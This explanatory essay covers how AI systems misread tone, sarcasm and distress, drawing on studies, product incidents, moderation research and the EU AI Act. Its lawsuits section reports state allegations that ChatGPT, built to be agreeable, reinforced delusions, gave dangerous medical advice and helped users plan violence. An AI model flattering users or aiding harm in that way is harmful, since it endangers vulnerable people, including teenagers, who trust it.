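OpenAI's later update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), deals with signs that build up over time. It explains that a request can look ordinary until somebody reads it alongside earlier messages. ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

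OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in its internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The summaries could also preserve a misreading. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. If a note recorded a dark joke as a warning sign, ChatGPT might treat a later harmless question with suspicion. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences for everyday replies with and without the summaries, but people who joke about death may be too rare to affect the average.

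### Why a well-liked reply can rest on a misreading

People often find models' replies to distress more empathic than human ones. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. People with a background in psychology wrote 290 of the replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 wrote 303. Independent raters gave the human replies an average empathy score of 3.71 and the models' replies 4.14 to 4.20.

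The human replies averaged 234 words, as many as GPT-4 Turbo's and more than those of the other two models, so length does not explain the difference. The models are now old, but the finding is not isolated. The researchers cite a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI.

The study also offers a reason for the models' success. The researchers identified ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings and giving advice. At least 97% of each model's replies included a paraphrase, and at least 90% included validation. Between 83% and 90% of the models' replies also followed the same order, with paraphrase and validation first, then advice and information mixed with more reassurance, compared with only 40% of the human replies.

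In a second sample of 1,000 posts, the template fitted 60% to 83% of replies by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, but only 6% of popular replies by Reddit users. The Reddit users were much more likely to describe similar experiences of their own.

A reply that follows this template can please raters without identifying the feeling behind a message. Suppose somebody writes, "my flatmate moved out today so I've got the whole place to myself lol 🙂". The reply "That's a big change, and it makes sense to have mixed feelings about it" would suit both a relieved writer and a lonely one, so it does not show which feeling the model detected. The raters had not written the posts, and they judged how empathic the replies were, not whether they matched what the writers felt.

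Questions would help distinguish the two writers, but they appeared in only 0.9% to 10.9% of the models' replies in the first sample. This may be partly due to the task, because someone who writes a single reply to a post may not expect to get an answer.

Even a model that reads an emotion correctly can give a reply that is well liked but unhelpful. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of nearly 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, points out that a reply can sound empathic while strengthening the person's negative view of events. If the student thinks that failing the resit proves they are stupid, "No wonder you feel that way" may comfort them but also confirm that belief.

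A better test would use pairs of writers who had sent nearly identical messages but felt differently. Each writer would see the model's replies to both messages and choose the one that fitted better. If writers chose the reply to their own message only half the time, the model would not be distinguishing their feelings, even if they liked both replies.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Agreeable replies are also at issue in court. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that it abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to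 plan violence. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the states say this violates their consumer protection laws.

OpenAI answers that no system can be perfect and that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It says it will keep adding safeguards and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

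These allegations are about what ChatGPT encouraged people to believe or do, and they do not depend on whether it misread anyone's tone. A chatbot that understood a user perfectly could still give the harmful replies the states describe.

### Compared with a hurried friend

A chatbot that reads distress imperfectly can still be useful to someone who would otherwise tell nobody, or tell a friend who skims the message between meetings. Models from 2024 identified half of the emotions that people had marked in their own posts, while groups of strangers identified less than a third. A model can also process a message as thoroughly at three in the morning as at noon.

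Some older models also compared well with trained people at judging replies to suicidal thoughts. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test in which a lower score means closer agreement with expert suicidologists. According to the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. GPT-4o scored 45.7, similar to counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, similar to untrained school staff. All three models rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did, so they may also overrate their own.

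The strongest reason for caution is that a model repeats its errors. If three friends each have a 40% chance of missing a hint, and their mistakes are independent, there is only a 6.4% chance that all three will miss it. Sending the hint to one model three times offers much less protection, because if the model can't interpret the slang in the hint, it will probably miss it every time. It will also miss the hint from everyone else who uses that slang, and they may all belong to the same age group or community.

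Repeated errors are at least easier to find and correct. If a developer discovers that a model misreads "barcode", one update can fix the problem for all its users, whereas people's friends would each have to learn the term separately. But the developer may not hear about the error, because a person whose hint went unnoticed is unlikely to report it.

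## Models that interpret messages between people

Misreadings are harder to catch when a model interprets one person's message for someone else than when a chatbot misreads its own user, who can correct it. If software summarizes "Great, another meeting 🙄" as "Pleased about the next meeting", the recipient has little reason to doubt the summary, and the sender may never see it.

### Jokes in search answers

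For some searches, Google shows an AI Overview, an answer that a language model writes from retrieved web pages, with links to those pages. The pages may be earnest, sarcastic or satirical, but the answer is usually matter-of-fact.

Google launched its AI Overviews feature for everyone in the United States in May 2024. People soon shared answers that gave serious advice on how many rocks to eat or suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Lifehacker reports that users traced the glue advice to an 11-year-old Reddit post. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the mistakes, Google blamed sarcastic and trolling forum posts. The rock answer came from satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, so the search engine found little else.

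AI Overviews can state something false when they repeat a joke or sarcastic post as if it were sincere. Google argues that the overviews generally don't make things up, because they rely on top search results, but relying on those results doesn't prevent this error.

The company limited satire and potentially misleading advice from users' posts in its answers, but Fortune (2024) describes a later answer that repeated the glue advice and cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Filtering out forum jokes won't necessarily stop jokes quoted in a serious publication.

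Google has since announced that its AI answers would preview online discussions, name the writer or community, and link to the full conversation (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). Readers who see that advice comes from a joke forum have a clue that it may not be serious, which the glue answer didn't give them.

The problem persists. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) describes at least 20 cases, found by the news site Futurism, in which AI Overviews presented fictional monsters as real. The monsters come from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project whose entries imitate dry research files. One entry is about a toaster that makes people refer to it in the first person, and the AI Overview answered as the toaster. Some answers were correct when another outlet repeated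 the searches. These cases involve fiction, not sarcasm, but the model also restated the words without the signs that they were not meant literally.

### Does sarcasm itself confuse the model?

In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) tested how sarcasm in retrieved text affects answers to factual questions. They had language models rewrite Wikipedia passages sarcastically, sometimes changing the facts as well. The models they tested are now old. The table shows how often each model answered correctly with an ordinary prompt.

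| | Original passages | All sarcastic, facts kept | Some sarcastic, with false facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6% | 45.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Large | 46.4% | 47.0% | 43.9% |

Sarcasm alone made little difference to accuracy, except perhaps for Llama 2 70B. Accuracy fell when sarcastic passages with false facts appeared before the correct ones. The experiment did not test the same false facts in a neutral tone, so it cannot show whether the models failed to detect the sarcasm or would have relied on the false facts in any tone.

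The researchers also trained a model to rewrite passages neutrally before another model read them. On true but sarcastic passages, Llama 2 70B's accuracy was 46.4% with a prompt that warned about tone and 52.3% with the neutral rewrites. But rewriting also raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 50.7% on passages that were already neutral, so some of the gain came from the rewriting itself rather than from removing sarcasm. Mistral Large did slightly worse with the neutral versions.

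In a follow-up, *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found that neutral rewriting brought an average gain of 2.8 percentage points on true sarcastic passages across Llama 2 and Qwen2 models, but almost none when some sarcastic passages were false. This makes sense, because rewriting the glue post neutrally would turn it into plain advice to put glue on a pizza and remove the best evidence that the writer was joking.

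### Summaries of messages

Apple introduced notification summaries on iPhones in autumn 2024. The software condenses a long message or a stack of notifications into a line or two on the lock screen. In the best-known mistake, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it summarized "that hike almost killed me" as "attempted suicide". TechSpot describes a similar case in which someone wrote that their personal trainer had "killed" them, and the summary read, "Trainer allegedly killed, need to go to the hospital."

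In another summary, a man read that his partner was "No longer in a relationship" and wanted belongings from the apartment. This may have been accurate, but he could not tell from it whether the sender was sad, furious or trying to be kind.

People shared these summaries because they were funny or alarming, so they do not show how often such mistakes happen. The first two also involve exaggeration rather than irony.

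Apple changed the feature after the BBC complained about false summaries of its news. According to Gizmodo's *Apple's Notifications Summaries Were So Bad It's Just Turning Them Off* (2025), a test version of the iPhone software stopped summarising news apps and put other summaries in italics. The italics show readers that the words are not the sender's, but they don't make the model better at interpreting messages such as a remark about a hike.

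*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the framing of 14.5% to 16% of the interviews and reviews they summarised, while Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model, did so for 34.5%. With Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The figures cover all changes of framing, not just lost sarcasm, and the models are out of date.

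A misleading summary can also cause errors in later steps. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) describes a system that uses a Qwen model to summarise discussions between programmers on GitHub and predict which will turn toxic. In one discussion, the summary presented sarcasm about an image's quality as ordinary criticism. The system missed 22 toxic discussions in total. It missed three of these because it failed to detect sarcasm or subtle tone, and ten involved subtler signals such as frustration.

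### Tone checkers and suggested replies

Some autistic people find it hard to interpret sarcasm and emoji in messages, or worry that others will find their own messages rude. Haroon and Dogar (2024), in *TwIPS*, built a texting application that used GPT-4 to help with both. It sends the conversation to the model and has three features:

- Interpret describes the tone and meaning of an incoming message and explains ambiguous phrases and emoji.
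- Preview predicts how the recipient will react to a draft.
- Suggest offers a softer version if Preview considers the draft blunt.

Eight autistic adults tried it in conversations with Ben, an invented friend. First they planned a surprise party using a script, then they planned a trip while GPT-4 wrote Ben's replies. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like to keep using each feature. Interpret averaged 6.25, Preview 5.88 and Suggest 5.13.

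Participants liked being able to check a message without asking the sender about it, especially in group chats and on dating apps. One found it helpful to learn that a skull emoji can mean laughter. Another usually sent friends screenshots of drafts to ask whether they sounded all right, and thought Preview would be more convenient.

They also gave Interpret 6.5 out of 7 for correctly identifying tone and meaning. This is weak evidence of accuracy because GPT-4 also wrote the messages it interpreted in the second conversation, so no human sender could say what they meant. Those messages, written under instructions to include sarcasm and jokes, were also an easier test than a friend's private jokes would be.

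Suggest was less popular because it sometimes changed what people meant. When Ben proposed inviting others to the party, one draft reply was "umm... is that necessary?" Suggest changed it to a question about whether to keep the party small or invite everyone. One participant objected that the new version no longer expressed a preference. Preview could also identify a message's tone correctly but wrongly flag it as a problem. It warned one participant that Ben might find a dislike of large groups dismissive, and she said she meant to convey that dislike.

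One participant worried about trusting Interpret too much and asked for a measure of its certainty. Two others wanted senders to see the interpretation so that they could correct it.

A more basic objection is that such tools treat one group's way of writing as correct. The "double empathy problem" is the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so the difficulty does not lie only with autistic people. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) argues that models should let users set their preferred style rather than assume that autistic users need to adapt to "typical" communication. One of the TwIPS participants similarly said that non-autistic people "need to meet me halfway!"

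Later tools have tried to teach non-autistic people instead. *NeuroBridge* (2025), developed with autistic advisers, uses simulated conversations to show users how they might mistake a direct message for a rude one, or interpret an emoji differently from its sender. Its evaluation had 12 participants. *NeuroWise* (2026) coaches users during practice conversations and explains what their autistic partner may be experiencing. Practising with a simulated partner is useful only if the simulation resembles real autistic people, who differ from each other as much as other people do.

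These approaches can work together. An autistic reader who wants an explanation of a sarcastic remark benefits from Interpret even if nobody asks them to write differently. The objection applies much more strongly to Suggest, which changes the message the other person receives.

### Moderation and customer service

A moderation system decides whether to remove a comment or send it to a person, often without the conversation around it. If it removes a joke, the writer may see only that the comment is gone. *Moderating Harm* (2025), a test of GPT, Gemini and Claude models on YouTube comments, found that the models sometimes mistook humour and sarcasm for bullying. GPT flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which human reviewers considered ordinary exaggerated criticism.

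Such mistakes can be a small share of what a system flags. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) used a classifier to flag toxic posts by fans of romance video games on Weibo and Reddit. The classifier sometimes mistook sarcastic complaints about game companies for abuse, but in the samples of flagged posts that researchers checked, only 2% on Weibo and 4% on Reddit were benign. It flagged 22.2% of posts in the general Weibo community, so about four in every 1,000 posts there would be harmless but flagged. It also missed about a fifth of toxic posts.

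The 2% of flagged Weibo posts that were benign may understate the number of harsh but legitimate complaints. In the same sample, 68% of the posts were directly hostile, and the remaining 30% were neither hostile in that way nor benign. Whether a company should remove that 30% depends on its rules as well as on how the model interprets the posts.

In *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026), a group of Chinese models made more mistakes when classifying texts in *yinyang* style, a snide, ironic way of writing. Human annotators agreed on only 52.9% of these texts. Their kappa of 0.299 implies they would have agreed on about 33% by chance, so many of the texts had no clear answer.

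Prompting the models to watch for irony reduced errors by 9.6 percentage points, while a general instruction to be careful reduced them by only 2.0. Rewriting the texts in a plain style increased errors, which is further evidence against removing tone before a model reads a message. One model, Kimi-K3, did equally well on ironic and ordinary texts, but the researchers could not tell whether it recognized the irony or gave nearly every text the same label.

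In customer service, software can make the opposite mistake. If it takes "Brilliant, my parcel is lost again" for praise, it may leave the complaint unanswered and raise the company's satisfaction score. The closest measurement concerns politeness instead of sarcasm. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) examined 39 negative Japanese reviews that mDeBERTa, an older and smaller model, had misclassified as positive. All but one used indirect or positive wording. Large language models correctly classified 32 or 33 of the 39 (82% to 85%). The researchers selected these reviews because mDeBERTa had failed on them, so the figures do not show how often either kind of model misreads complaints in general.

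The large models also misclassified 14 to 21 positive French reviews as negative, mostly ones that mentioned a problem or contained a word such as "mais" ("but"). If a company adjusted its software to catch more hidden complaints, the software would probably make more of these errors.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces and voices, but Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data.

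The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply that definition to the ban. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, the ban does not cover, for example, software that infers emotions from written text without using biometric data. The ban would cover a call centre that used webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger.

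Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the guidelines do count keystroke patterns as biometric data. An employer therefore cannot legally infer stress from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but this ban does not stop it from running the typed words through a model. The guidelines also extend the ban to inferring intentions, so software that detects sarcasm in employees' voices might be illegal too.

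One argument for the distinction is that people can choose their words more easily than they can control their voice or face. But if a model wrongly marks an employee as hostile, the employee could suffer the same consequences whether it analysed their words or their voice or face. Other laws, including data protection law, may still restrict an employer's analysis of staff messages. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could interpret the ban differently.

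The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that, outside workplaces and education, the ban does not apply even to biometric systems. The ban therefore does little to regulate the search answers, message summaries and moderation systems described above.

### Designs that let people check the reading

Showing the original message is the best-supported precaution. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate products on a five-point scale after reading the product description, then again after an AI summary of reviews and after some actual reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews, and half saw it after. The table shows how far the summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction, calculated from the study's regression.

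| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Summaries had much more influence on people who had not yet read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summaries, and when the two conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. An application that shows the original message beside or above its summary should therefore limit the damage from a misreading, but a link to the original would not help people who don't open it.

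The experiment used reviews of products such as a camera and a dog leash, so the effect could differ for messages from a friend. Negative summaries may also have moved people more because the product descriptions had already made a good impression. If the difference applies to messages, a summary that wrongly makes a colleague sound angry could do more harm than one that wrongly makes them sound pleased.

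The main reason to offer more than one reading is that people often disagree about what a message means. If human annotators agree on only about half of a set of ironic texts, a single confident label hides that uncertainty. For "Great, another meeting", an application could show "probably annoyed, but possibly pleased if the last one went well", so the reader knows to check how the last meeting went. The studies above did not test whether people make better decisions with two readings, and a second reading for every message would soon become tiresome. One TwIPS participant feared that too many underlined phrases would cause anxiety.

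Marking text as uncertain has a similar limit. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a misinformation detector that flags ironic text as uncertain but cannot tell whether it is a joke or a false claim. The flag helps if a person then reads the original, but it is nearly useless when the system removes everything it flags. A percentage would be more informative, but only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

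Two TwIPS participants suggested letting the sender, who knows what the message meant, see and correct the interpretation. This works like a clarifying question, except that the sender has to act only when the interpretation is wrong. The hiker could have changed "attempted suicide" to "tired but fine" before anyone panicked. This approach would suit messages between friends better than old forum posts, whose writers may no longer be around to correct a misreading.
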